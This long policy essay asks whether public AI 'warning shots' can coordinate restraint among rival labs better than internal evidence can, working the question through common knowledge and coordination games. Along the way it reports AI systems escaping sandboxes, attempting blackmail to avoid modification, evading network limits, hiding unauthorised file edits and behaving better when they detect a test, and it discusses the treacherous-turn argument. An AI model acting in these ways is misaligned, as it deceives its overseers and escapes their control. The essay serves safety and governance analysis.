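# AI warning shots and internal laboratory evidence: which can coordinate restraint among rivals?

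## What a warning shot is, and why one might coordinate restraint

In AI safety, a warning shot is a real-world AI failure that outsiders can see, that falls short of catastrophe, and that is evidence of a larger danger. That danger is usually misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims or uses means that its developers did not intend and would reject. People who work on AI policy have long wondered whether a warning shot might lead competing companies and governments to slow down together. The question became less hypothetical in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" for itself and for the world in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

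Several companies, and several states behind them, are racing to build more capable AI systems, and each expects to lose a good deal by coming second. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models an extreme version in which the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) takes the prize and the runner-up gets roughly nothing. AGI is a system that can do all the cognitive work humans do. Safety testing takes time, so a competitor who does less of it moves faster. Tan calls this delay by its common name, the "alignment tax".

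Restraint means that a developer or a state slows, limits or delays training or deployment and loses some competitive ground by doing so. OpenAI showed unilateral restraint when it delayed training runs for its most advanced models after the July attack. Restraint among states could go much further. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a "Halt", a global moratorium on frontier AI until the field has justified confidence that it can resume without catastrophic risk. War on the Rocks' *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* warns that the industry's recent calls to pace the frontier could become "performative restraint". A company that endorses caution but keeps to its schedule has not shown restraint, because it gives up no competitive ground.

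Internal evidence is the test results, logs and staff judgements about a model's behaviour that come from the laboratory that built it. In late May, for example, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not see the significance of this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed, and failed to act on, several such signs. In this case the evidence did not get from one part of the company to another, let alone to a competitor.

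### What a warning shot is not

Writers often conflate warning shots with laboratory demonstrations, near misses, misuse and catastrophe. The differences matter because each kind reaches a different audience and prompts a different remedy.

In a laboratory demonstration, researchers set up the situation in which the model misbehaves. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of models that tried blackmail to avoid modification. It complains that the world met such results with "a collective shrug" and always had an excuse: the behaviour appeared only a small fraction of the time, the scenario was contrived, or perhaps the model was playing a role.

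A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, through luck or a late intervention. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 essay on which events would provoke a useful response, gives the example of catching an AI system copying its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to somewhere outside its developer's control. Such a near miss is only internal evidence unless the laboratory publishes it, which would give outsiders something close to a warning shot, though one without any damage.

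In cases of misuse, a person directs an AI system to do harm. In 2025 Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, partly disrupted a hacking campaign in which an AI agent carried out most of the operation for its human users. Because the agent was doing what its users asked, the campaign showed much more about weak safeguards than about whether AI systems will pursue aims of their own. There is no settled view on whether misuse counts as a warning shot, though *Warning shots for AI existential risk* includes it among the possible ones. But the obvious remedy for misuse is tighter access and better defences, often using more AI, and a company can provide both without slowing down.

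People cannot correct course after a catastrophe. Barnett and Scher most fear one in which AI systems disempower humanity in pursuit of goals that conflict with its interests. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, has proposed a five-level severity scale for loss of control over AI. IST's *Q&A* (2026) distinguishes Level 3 from Level 4 by reversibility. At Level 3 people can still step in and change course, but at Level 4 they start to lose that ability. A warning shot is therefore useful as a warning only if it falls at Level 3 or below.

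### The missing fire alarm

*There’s No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the best-known essay behind the idea, argues that no adequate signal will ever come. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), opened it with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled out a questionnaire while smoke seeped into the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. Of eight groups of three students, five did nothing, even when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough. A student who sat with two actors feigning indifference responded only 10% of the time. The students didn't want to look panicky, so they stayed outwardly calm while checking the others, who also looked calm.

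Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave. An alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, since most alarms turn out to be false, but people walk out anyway because each person knows that all the others have heard it too. This is roughly common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows and everyone knows that everyone knows. On his reading, the students held back because they worried that others believed differently, and more smoke does not remove that worry.

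He then argued that AGI would have no equivalent, because every sign of it would remain open to dispute. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers learned something about progress in AI, but they also learned that chess was easier to mechanise than they had thought. People could draw the same conclusion about the task after any milestone. Leading researchers also tend to judge how far away AGI is by how hard their own work feels, and it feels hard until very late.

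The essay's argument needs some adjustment to apply to warning shots. It concerns the arrival of AGI, and a win at a board game is easier to dismiss than a break-in at another company. Also, a student who leaves the room alone risks embarrassment, but a laboratory that stops alone falls behind its rivals, even if it is free to worry in public. It therefore needs some reason to expect that they will stop too. Finally, people who hear a fire alarm already know what to do. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* accordingly includes having a well-formed policy response and well-placed advocates ready when the event comes among its conditions for success.

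The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed warning shots more fully in his 2022 report on power-seeking AI. He used the term broadly, for cases where a comparatively weak AI system makes a misaligned attempt to gain power and people notice and correct it, including cases that researchers deliberately provoke in containment. He wanted these to come early, when they are easier to control and leave more time for research. But he thought it too optimistic to rely on them, for reasons that still hold.

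Carlsmith pointed out that recognising a problem is different from solving it. A developer who penalises a model for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that would get detected. More capable systems are also better at predicting which misbehaviour their developers will catch, so warnings may become rarer while the underlying problem remains, and the decline will look like success. Finally, some actors will press ahead despite knowing the danger, because they think the risk is smaller or the reward is worth it. Carlsmith compared this to climate change, which remains unsolved even though the first calculations of the greenhouse effect date from 1896 and scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s. But he allowed that a frightening enough failure could bring recalls, laws or even international bans that look out of the question beforehand. He noted that nuclear accidents had contributed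 to large cuts in the use of nuclear power in countries like the United States.

### Whether warning shots will occur at all

Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom did most to spread an older view, that a truly dangerous AI system would give no warning. A system that understood its situation would expect its developers to retrain it if they caught it misbehaving, so it would behave well while it was weak and act only once it expected to win. The first public evidence would then arrive together with the catastrophe, and waiting for that evidence would be fatal.

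By 2026 some writers on AI safety thought this picture fitted actual AI development badly. Developers retrain and replace their models often, so a model that expects to lose its present aims in the next round of training may act before it is strong enough and fail. A model that trusted itself to shape its successors' aims could still wait. Capabilities are also uneven, or "jagged", a term that *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* credits to the policy researcher Helen Toner. A jagged system may be expert at finding security holes but poor at judging its own chances, which makes partial failure likely. If progress stalls or slows, the period in which systems can do damage but cannot win also grows longer.

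The July attack is evidence for this later view, since the agents were able to break into another company's servers and were caught. But the older view can fall back on an argument that *If Anyone Builds It* made in August 2025. It argued that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make clumsy mistakes, so any survivable disaster will almost necessarily come from a much weaker system, and people will draw lessons about weaker systems. The first press coverage partly supports this. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) treated the attack as a warning to those who defend hospitals, utilities and financial firms, and reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington that week pushing for a quick rollout of the company's latest model.

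IST raises the separate concern that loss of control may build up gradually, through small deceptions that staff write off as glitches, with no single event to react to. That possibility remains open however one interprets July, so the argument for warning shots covers only some of the ways AI could go wrong.

### The argument

The case for expecting a warning shot to do what laboratory findings have not done runs as follows.

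1. Competing developers and states would hold back if each were sure enough that the others would.
2. Internal evidence does not make them sure enough.
3. A vivid public event does, because all of them see it and know that the others have seen it.
4. They read the event the same way.
5. So the event can produce restraint that internal evidence cannot.

A public event can coordinate restraint even if it is weaker evidence than the laboratory's own logs. It may well be weaker, just as a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is. Its effect depends on who has seen it and what each rival can therefore assume about the others. These steps show only that such an event can lead to restraint.

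Premise 1 is false if each side does better by racing whatever the other does, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Models disagree on whether restraint can hold. Tan reports that in a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins. He argues that once a race is under way, a catastrophe that would fall on everyone alike does not affect each racer's decision about when to deploy, so warning shots will fail to deter anyone. His result depends heavily on the winner taking everything, and sharing the prize is one of the remedies he proposes. Real developers may also think conditionally. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) notes that Anthropic's policy allows it to lower required safeguards if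 another developer passes a capability threshold without them. This ties Anthropic's caution to what its rivals are doing, though it is far from a promise to hold back if they do.

Premise 2 is false if laboratories can already show one another their findings credibly enough for each to count on the others' response. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* suggests that they cannot. The big developers have clear internal triggers for stricter safety measures, but these remain "internally focused and siloed by hazard category", so in a crisis the companies would be having the critical conversations for the first time, or without knowing how the others reason. Disclosure is also patchy. According to Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, OpenAI seems to have known for months before the public did that its agents had taken over an old German-language wiki.

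Premise 3 is false if the event does not move decision-makers, or if they are unsure whether it moved their rivals. An event's severity alone does not determine how people respond to it. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* contrasts two cyberattacks. The first, in 2015, cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours but made little lasting impression outside the security community. The second, a 2021 ransomware attack on the US fuel supplier Colonial Pipeline, did no physical damage but led to queues at petrol stations, panic buying and the direct involvement of the White House.

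Premise 4 is false if the rivals all see the event but draw different lessons from it. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* raises the concern that people will reframe or dismiss a warning that might once have unified a nation, or that it will be lost in the noise. *If Anyone Builds It* gives a more specific example, in which a terrorist uses AI to make a bioweapon. The laboratories could all respond to this disaster by saying that the real risk was always AI in the wrong hands, and that they must therefore hurry to build better AI to defend against pandemics.

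## Why knowing is not enough: the coordination problem worked through

Suppose two rival laboratories each find, in their own tests, that their latest models will switch off monitoring when they get the chance. Both laboratories know of the danger, but neither knows that the other does. If each is willing to slow down only if the other does too, neither has a reason to slow down yet. Premises 2 and 3 of the argument both depend on what is missing here, which philosophers and game theorists have defined fairly exactly.

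### Mutual knowledge, common knowledge and common p-belief

A fact is mutual knowledge in a group if every member knows it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) points out, this implies nothing about what members think the others know. The two laboratories have mutual knowledge of the danger, but either may still think the other is unaware of it.

Mutual knowledge comes in levels. At the first level everyone knows the fact, at the second everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose laboratories A and B each find the danger and mail their test reports to each other, and both reports arrive. Each now knows that the other knows, so they have reached the second level. They have not reached the third, because neither can be sure that its own report arrived, so A doesn't know whether B knows that A has found the danger, and B is in the same position.

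Common knowledge consists of all these levels, continuing without end. The two laboratories would have it if their heads of safety sat in the same room, in plain view of each other, while an outside tester presented the results, because neither could then doubt at any level what the other knew.

In his 1969 book *Convention*, the philosopher David Lewis explained how a group can have common knowledge without anyone holding an endless list of levels in mind. He started from a public basis, which in this example is the presentation, and set three conditions. Everyone must have reason to believe that the presentation took place, and the fact that it took place must give everyone reason to believe that the others have reason to believe this too, and reason to believe in the danger. Lewis also assumed that the group's members know that they share standards of reasoning and background information.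 Each person then has reason to believe every level, whether or not anyone thinks them through. Lewis later regretted the word "knowledge", since people can have all of these reasons to believe something false. His assumption about shared reasoning also matters for premise 4, because two laboratories that draw different conclusions from one presentation have common knowledge that it happened but not of the danger.

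The economist Robert Aumann defined common knowledge mathematically in 1976. His definition builds a list of possibilities, starting with the actual situation. It adds every possibility that A can't tell apart from the actual one, then every possibility that B can't tell apart from any of those on the list, and keeps alternating between A and B until nothing new appears. A fact is common knowledge if it is true in every possibility on the final list.

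For example, suppose that only A's tests can detect the danger, and that if they do, A sends B a note, which may get lost. If the note arrives, both laboratories know of the danger. But A can't be sure that it arrived, and if it had been lost, B couldn't have ruled out that there was no danger. A therefore can't be sure that B knows of the danger, so the danger is not common knowledge.

Publicly announcing a fact that everyone already knows can change what people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why with an old puzzle about diners who have barbecue sauce on their faces. In the version with two messy diners, each sees the other's face but not her own, so each already knows that at least one of them is messy. The cook announces this anyway and says that he will keep ringing a bell until everyone messy has wiped her face. Neither moves at the first ring. Each then reasons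 that if she were clean, the other would have seen only clean faces and wiped her own at once, so both wipe their faces at the second ring. Both diners already knew what the cook announced, but from the announcement each learned that the other knew it too.

Strict common knowledge is rare outside such examples, because someone may always have been distracted. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) replaces certainty with a probability p. A fact is common p-belief when all members of the group give it a probability of p or more, all are at least that confident that the whole group does so, and so on without end. An equivalent definition is easier to check. An event is p-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone believes with probability at least p that it has happened. A fact is common p-belief if some p-evident event has occurred and, whenever that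 event occurs, everyone believes the fact with probability at least p.

Suppose A's note has a 90% chance of arriving. When it arrives, B is certain that it has and A is 90% confident. The delivery is therefore 0.9-evident. Both laboratories are also sure of the danger when the note arrives, so the danger is common 0.9-belief between them, though still not common knowledge.

### A game between two laboratories

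How confident a laboratory must be that its rival will show restraint depends on what it stands to win or lose. The payoffs below are illustrative, but they let us calculate the required confidence exactly. Each laboratory chooses between restraint and racing without seeing the other's choice.

| | The danger is real | There is no danger |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 4 each | 2 each |
| One restrains, one races | restrainer 0, racer 3 | restrainer 0, racer 5 |
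| Both race | 2 each | 3 each |

If there is no danger, racing is better whatever the rival does: it pays 5 instead of 2 against a rival who restrains, and 3 instead of 0 against one who races. If the danger is real, the best choice depends on the rival. Restraint pays 4 instead of 3 when the rival restrains, but 0 instead of 2 when the rival races. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side wants to hold back if it has enough assurance that the other will. (If a lone racer got more than 4 here, racing would pay regardless and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.)

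A laboratory that is certain of the danger believes its rival will show restraint with probability q. If the laboratory restrains itself, it gets 4 if the rival does too and nothing otherwise, for an expected payoff of 4q. If it races, it gets 3 if the rival shows restraint and 2 otherwise, for an expected payoff of 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. Restraint is at least as good as racing when 4q ≥ 2 + q, or q ≥ 2/3. This threshold belief is the lowest probability of the rival's restraint at which the laboratory's own restraint is a best choice.

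So a laboratory that is certain of the danger will still race if it thinks there is only a 60% chance that its rival will hold back. More tests of its own model won't change this, because its doubt is about what the rival will do.

Now let the laboratory be less than certain, and let d be the probability it gives to the danger. It is easiest to work with the gain from choosing restraint over racing. If the danger is real, that gain is 1 when the rival restrains and −2 when the rival races. If there is no danger, the gain is −3 either way (2 minus 5, or 0 minus 3). The expected gain is therefore

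d[q − 2(1 − q)] − 3(1 − d) = 3dq + d − 3.

This is zero or more when

q ≥ (3 − d)/(3d).

Because restraint costs the same 3 in the harmless case whatever the rival does, q only has to be the probability that the rival restrains if the danger is real. The formula gives these thresholds:

| Probability of danger (d) | Confidence needed in the rival (q) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 67% |
| 95% | 72% |
| 90% | 78% |
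| 85% | 84% |
| 80% | 92% |
| 75% | 100% |

At d = 3/4 the laboratory has to be certain that its rival will hold back. Below that, the required probability is greater than 1, so restraint is impossible however much the laboratory trusts its rival. This cut-off depends on the payoffs I have assumed. If the loss from needless restraint were 1 instead of 3, for example, restraint would be possible down to d = 1/2.

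The rival has the same payoffs. Suppose A is certain of the danger but thinks there is a 40% chance that B's staff put the probability of danger below 75%, which would lead B to race. A can then put the probability of B's restraint at 60% at most, below the two-thirds A needs to hold back. A therefore races, even if B is in fact just as worried as A is.

B may be making the same calculation about A. A will hold back only if it is confident enough that B will, B will hold back only if it is confident enough that A is confident enough, and so on. This regress is why the higher levels of knowledge matter in practice. Common knowledge of the danger would remove the doubt at every level. When both laboratories are certain of the danger, the game has two equilibria, or outcomes in which neither side gains by changing its choice alone. In one, both hold back, and in the other, both race. Common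 knowledge makes mutual restraint possible, but the laboratories still have to expect it of each other.

### The electronic mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) describes a case in which the obvious remedy, talking until each side is sure enough, fails completely. The version here uses the set-up from *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs* (Strzalecki, 2014), in which two generals must decide whether to attack, but replaces the generals with laboratories and uses the payoffs from the table above.

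The danger is real with probability one half. Only A's tests can detect it, and they are never wrong. If they find the danger, A's computer automatically sends a message to B's. B's computer confirms receipt, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 10% chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops as soon as one does. Each laboratory then sees how many messages its own computer has sent, and chooses. It can't tell whether its last message or the reply was lost.

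The induction starts from the case in which A has nothing to report.

1. *A's tests find nothing.* A knows that there is no danger, so A races.
2. *B has received nothing.* Either there is no danger, or there is one and A's first message was lost. The first has a probability of 50% and the second of 5%, so B puts the danger at 1 in 11, or about 9%. This is far below 75%, so B races.
3. *A has found the danger and sent a message, but has heard nothing back.* Either the message was lost, which happens 10% of the time, or it arrived and B's confirmation was lost, which happens 9% of the time (90% of 10%). So there is a 53% chance that B received nothing, in which case B races, by step 2. A can give B's restraint a probability of 47% at most. It needs 67%, so it races, although it is certain of the danger.
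4. *B has received A's message and confirmed it, but has heard nothing more.* Both laboratories now know of the danger. But the odds are the same as before. There is a 53% chance that B's confirmation was lost, which leaves A in the position of step 3, where it races. So B races.
5. *A has received one confirmation and sent a second message, but has heard nothing more.* There is a 53% chance that the second message was lost, which leaves B in the position of step 4, where it races. So A races.

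The same reasoning applies at every later step. A laboratory that has received fifty confirmations still thinks it slightly more likely than not that its own last message was lost. If that message was lost, the rival is one step further back, and the previous step showed that a laboratory in that position races. Each confirmation adds another level of mutual knowledge, yet both laboratories always race and get 2 each, when both could have had 4.

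A more reliable channel doesn't help either. If each message is lost with probability ε, a laboratory waiting for a reply assigns probability 1/(2 − ε) to its own message having been lost and (1 − ε)/(2 − ε) to its having arrived. With a loss rate of 1%, the probability that it arrived is 49.7%. This approaches one half as the channel improves but never reaches it. But with common knowledge, both laboratories could exercise restraint. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) calls this a sharp discontinuity, because knowledge to any finite depth gives a different prediction from common knowledge.

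The induction works only if the threshold for restraint is above one half. From the third step onwards, a laboratory can expect at most a little under a 50% chance of its rival's restraint, which is too low only because the threshold in this game is 67%. If a lone restrainer in the dangerous case got 1.5 instead of 0, restraint would yield 1.5 + 2.5q against 2 + q for racing, and the threshold would drop to 1/3. The induction would then fail at step 3, because A could restrain on a 47% chance that B had received the message, provided that A expected B to restrain on receiving it.

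Rubinstein's original game has the same requirement in another form. The loss from taking the risky action alone is larger than the gain from taking it together, so the threshold is above one half. For laboratories, this suggests that reducing the loss to a company that stops alone, for example by guaranteeing it a share of later contracts, could enable joint restraint even where fifty confirmations can't.

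### How far the result carries over

Messages between real laboratories can fail even though their computers don't drop one email in ten. A message might reach a lawyer but not the executive who decides, or the executive might suspect a bluff. In the weeks before the July attack, warning signs failed to get from one team at OpenAI to the leaders who needed them. It is therefore reasonable to assume a small chance of failure at each step, but it is less clear that this would keep laboratories from coordinating.

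#### Fewer messages can work better

The confirmations cause the problem. In the single-note case, the note has a 90% chance of arriving and B can't acknowledge it. If B receives it, B knows of the danger and knows that A does too. A is 90% confident that B has the note. Since this is above the 67% threshold, there is an equilibrium in which A restrains whenever it finds the danger and B restrains whenever it gets the note. With automatic confirmations, if A hears nothing back, its confidence that B has the note drops to 47%, below the threshold. B therefore has to worry that A has heard nothing, which starts the induction.

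Common p-belief explains the difference. With the single note, the danger is common 0.9-belief once the note arrives. Because both laboratories are sure of the danger itself, any p of at least 0.67 would have been enough. With confirmations, the danger is never common p-belief for any p above 0.47, however many messages get through. Coordination therefore depends on the confidence that holds at every level of the chain, and the number of levels is a poor guide to it.

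Two published variations of the game allow coordination. In Binmore and Samuelson's *Coordinated action in the Electronic Mail Game* (2001), messages are voluntary and carry a payoff penalty. The game has several equilibria, including one in which players coordinate after a single message and another in which they ignore messages. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) adds a mediator who informs both players in the same way. They can then coordinate with at most mutual knowledge, as long as messages fail rarely enough. With the payoffs used here, if a mediator sent both laboratories the same warning, restraint could survive a failure rate of up to one in three. The limit would be 22% if the warning left them only 90% sure of the danger.

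These variations make restraint possible by changing who sends which messages to whom, and real industries may not be able to arrange that. *Faulty Communication* finds that Rubinstein's result still holds when the timing of messages is more realistic, and when there are more than two players who meet publicly but never all together. Half a dozen AI companies that talk in pairs and small groups seem to be in a similar position.

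#### People stop reasoning early

Rubinstein doubted that anyone would behave as his game predicts. He thought that people who had exchanged many messages would act as if they had common knowledge, because they don't reason by mathematical induction.

Strzalecki turned this intuition into a theorem. He assumed that each player can reason through only a limited number of steps and believes the other can manage fewer. Under fairly general assumptions about those beliefs, there is a finite number of messages after which all players can coordinate, however many steps they can manage. Suppose the least reflective laboratories hold back once they receive three messages. A more thoughtful laboratory that expects to face one of these will also hold back once it is sure that three messages have arrived. A still more thoughtful one that expects to face either kind will do the same. The result holds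 even if some players can reason without limit, as long as there aren't too many of them. But he proved only that coordination is possible, and whether it happens depends on what people expect of the least reflective players. If everyone expects those players to race, the more thoughtful ones have no reason to hold back.

Strzalecki also reports an experiment on a variant of the game, published by the economist Colin Camerer in 2003. The subjects coordinated after a certain number of messages, but they needed more and more messages as they repeated the game, until they could no longer coordinate. Strzalecki suggests that limited reasoning describes how people play at first, and that the standard theory may do better with practice. If so, laboratories facing their first real emergency have a better chance of coordinating than the induction implies, but that chance shrinks after several false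 starts.

#### The canteen experiment

Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020), in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, tested a game with a similar structure on 802 people. Two colleagues arrive at work ten minutes apart, between 8:10 and 9:10, and each knows only their own arrival time. If both arrive before 9:00, they would like to meet in the canteen for coffee. If either arrives at 9:00 or later, both should go straight to their offices. The worst outcome is for one to go to the canteen and the other to the office.

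Someone who arrives at 8:50 has time for coffee, but the colleague may arrive at 9:00, too late for it. Someone who arrives at 8:40 knows that both have time, but the colleague may arrive at 8:50 and worry that the other will arrive at 9:00. Arriving ten minutes earlier adds one level of mutual knowledge, much as a confirmation does in the electronic mail game, but no arrival time is early enough for common knowledge. Two players can rule out a mismatch only by both going to the office every day.

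The main group, 680 people recruited online, played in pairs for up to ten rounds. Each player started with a $10 bonus and lost a cent or two in a round that went well, but up to $9.21 in a mismatch. Two players who always went to the office and said they were certain of their choice would have kept $9.80 each. The average player kept $2.36, and only 46 of the 340 pairs finished all ten rounds with any bonus left.

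Across the whole experiment, which also included 122 university students, about half of the players who arrived at 8:50 went to the canteen, as did about 90% of those who arrived at 8:40. These proportions barely changed over the rounds, even though almost half of the pairs that included someone arriving at 8:50 ended in a mismatch. Students who had taken courses on reasoning about other people's knowledge did slightly better, but they didn't find the safe strategy either. Afterwards the experimenters asked what time would be safe if the two colleagues could agree on one in advance. Fewer than 4% gave the correct answer, that there is no such time, and 89% said that for someone who arrived at 8:10, it was common knowledge that both had arrived before 9:00.

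So people treat a level or two of mutual knowledge as if it were common knowledge, and take a risk on it. When both players arrived before 8:50, they met in the canteen more than 80% of the time. This is encouraging for restraint between laboratories, since a few credible exchanges might be enough to get both sides to try. However, the losses came from cases where one player was more confident than the other, which is a worrying sign.

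The comparison also makes restraint look easier for the laboratories than it is in one respect. A player who went to the office alone received the large penalty too, so someone who expected most colleagues to choose the canteen had good reason to follow them. A laboratory that races alone incurs no such penalty, and in the dangerous case it gets 3, which is more than it gets when both race. It therefore needs more confidence in its rival than the players needed in their colleagues.

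Devetag, Hosni and Sillari (2013), in *You Better Play 7*, found a more hopeful result in a different coordination game, where each pair's payoff depends on the lower of the two players' choices. After a short learning phase, some players received outside advice to pick the option that would pay best if both picked it, and the experimenters varied how much each player knew about what the other had been told. Even when the advice was only first-level mutual knowledge, players chose the best option more often than a control group without advice, and pairs reached the best outcome more often. But a test report on a model that switches off its monitoring, unlike this advice, describes a danger without recommending an action, so each laboratory still has to guess how the other will respond.

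## What laboratories know, and why the knowledge travels badly

In the games above, a laboratory's tests either found the danger or didn't, and they were never wrong. Much real internal evidence instead consists of small percentages, odd incidents and opinions, and two competent people can read the same results and disagree about whether the model is dangerous.

### What the evidence looks like

Internal evidence comes mostly from alignment tests, monitoring logs and staff judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview contains all three. Laboratories publish system cards with their models to report capability and safety tests. Anthropic published this one in April 2026, although it kept the model from general release.

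Alignment tests place a model in a constructed situation and count how often it misbehaves. The count means little if the model can tell it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, reported on training meant to stop models from covertly breaking rules. The training cut covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% of test runs to 0.4%. But trained models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness itself made covert action less likely. Part of the improvement may therefore exist only in tests. This awareness also rose during ordinary training for capability, so laboratories can expect the problem to grow.

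Signs that a model is considering whether it is being tested can also appear in its internal activity but not in its written reasoning. Anthropic examined both in Mythos Preview and found such unwritten signs in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural test suite. The company thought this rate low enough to trust its overall assessment. It hadn't applied the method to earlier models, so the figure doesn't show a trend.

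Monitoring logs record what a model does in training and in daily work. They are closer to real use, but the rates of misbehavior are tiny. Mythos Preview tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of training episodes, and in about 0.01% it reached the internet and downloaded data that let it shortcut its task. Anthropic had sampled several hundred thousand transcripts, so even 0.01% would mean dozens of successes. In internal use, staff saw "a few dozen significant incidents", nearly all with earlier versions. One such version found a way to edit files it had no permission to edit, then kept the edits out of the change history.

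Staff judgement matters most where the tests have become too easy. Mythos Preview did so well on Anthropic's automated research tasks that the company could no longer use them to tell whether the model fell short of automating AI research. Anthropic relied mainly on the view of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to employees and watched how they worked. It also surveyed 18 staff. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, but it didn't hold those discussions this time.

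Sometimes the evidence comes after the decision it should have informed. Before letting staff use an early version widely in February, Anthropic held a 24-hour review, running about a dozen assessments in parallel. The reviewers found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored use, and the company admitted that it hadn't known how much risk those early versions posed. A rival who saw all the results on the day of the decision would have been reassured.

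### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

The Mythos Preview card contains an unusually frank example. Anthropic tracks the combined capability of its models over time and found that progress had recently become between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast, depending on where the analysts divided the two periods. If AI systems had caused the speed-up by doing the research themselves, the model might have crossed one of the company's main danger thresholds. Anthropic concluded that human researchers had caused it, chiefly on the basis of interviews with the people responsible. It called the interviews its most direct evidence but also the piece "we are least able to substantiate publicly", because the details were commercially sensitive research, though some external reviewers saw more than the public did.

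Laboratories have the most difficulty sharing what they know with competitors, because the details that would convince a rival are often the ones that would help it catch up. As competition intensifies, a laboratory can share less without putting its position at risk.

The same trouble arose over the 2025 hacking campaign that Anthropic partly disrupted. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published on 13 November, Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labels GTG-1002. The group tricked Anthropic's coding tool into attacking about thirty organisations and got into a small number of them. The company estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work and that humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions per target. Anthropic first said the attack made thousands of requests per second, then corrected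 this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second, and outsiders had to take both versions on trust.

Security specialists objected. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant who complained that Anthropic hadn't given defenders a single indicator of compromise, a technical trace they could look for in their own systems. Dan Tentler, a cofounder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see logs, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. Even specialists therefore had little to go on except Anthropic's word, though neither complaint shows that its account was wrong.

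### What silence gives away

Laboratories also choose what to publish, but a well-known argument in economics implies that they can't use that choice to hide alarming results. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made the argument in 1981 about sellers who know the quality of their goods and can prove it if they wish.

Suppose a safety test gives a score from 0 to 100, where 100 is the most reassuring and every score is equally likely. The laboratory can publish its score or stay silent, but it can't publish a false one. It wants outsiders to think as well of its model as possible.

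1. If outsiders assume that a silent laboratory has an average score of 50, every laboratory with more than 50 will publish.
2. Outsiders then realise that silence means a score of 50 or less, which averages 25. Now every laboratory with more than 25 will publish.
3. Silence now means 25 or less, averaging 12.5, so laboratories above 12.5 publish, and so on.

The process, which economists call unravelling, stops only when observers take silence to mean a score of zero. All the results then become known, even though no law compels anyone to publish, because observers infer a bad result from silence.

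If rivals could infer danger from an AI laboratory's silence, warning shots would be much less necessary. The silence would be a public signal, because every rival can see that the laboratory has published nothing and knows that the others can see it too.

In 1985 the accounting scholar Ronald Dye explained why firms can often hide bad news by staying silent. A firm may be silent because it has no news, and it usually can't prove that. Suppose test scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and there is a 25% chance that a laboratory never ran the test. A quarter of all laboratories then have no score, and outsiders would expect a 50 from them. Another quarter, a third of those that did run the test, have scores below 33⅓, which average about 17. The average across both groups is 33⅓, so a laboratory that scores below that looks better if it doesn't publish, and the worst third of results stays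 hidden. Outsiders know this, but they can't tell which silent laboratories are hiding a low score and which half never ran the test.

More generally, let p be the probability that there is no score, and put scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The cut-off t is the score at which publishing and silence look equally good, so it has to equal the average that outsiders infer from silence:

t = [p/2 + (1 − p)t²/2] / [p + (1 − p)t]

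This simplifies to t = √p/(1 + √p). Even if outsiders are 99% sure that a score exists, the worst 9% of scores stay hidden, and those would matter most for restraint.

With frontier AI, outsiders may not know that a model exists, let alone whether anyone has tested it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) recounts that in August 2026 Anthropic described a "Model 2" that it had no plans to release. Staff were already using it "heavily" for coding, data generation and work by AI agents. Anthropic's own policy requires it to publish regular Risk Reports and to update the analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. These requirements reduce p at certain dates, but between those dates a rival can't distinguish a laboratory with nothing to report from one with a bad result. Even when a report is published, the public may not see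 all of it. Anthropic's system card for its later Mythos 5.1 model links to a redacted version of the August 2026 Risk Report.

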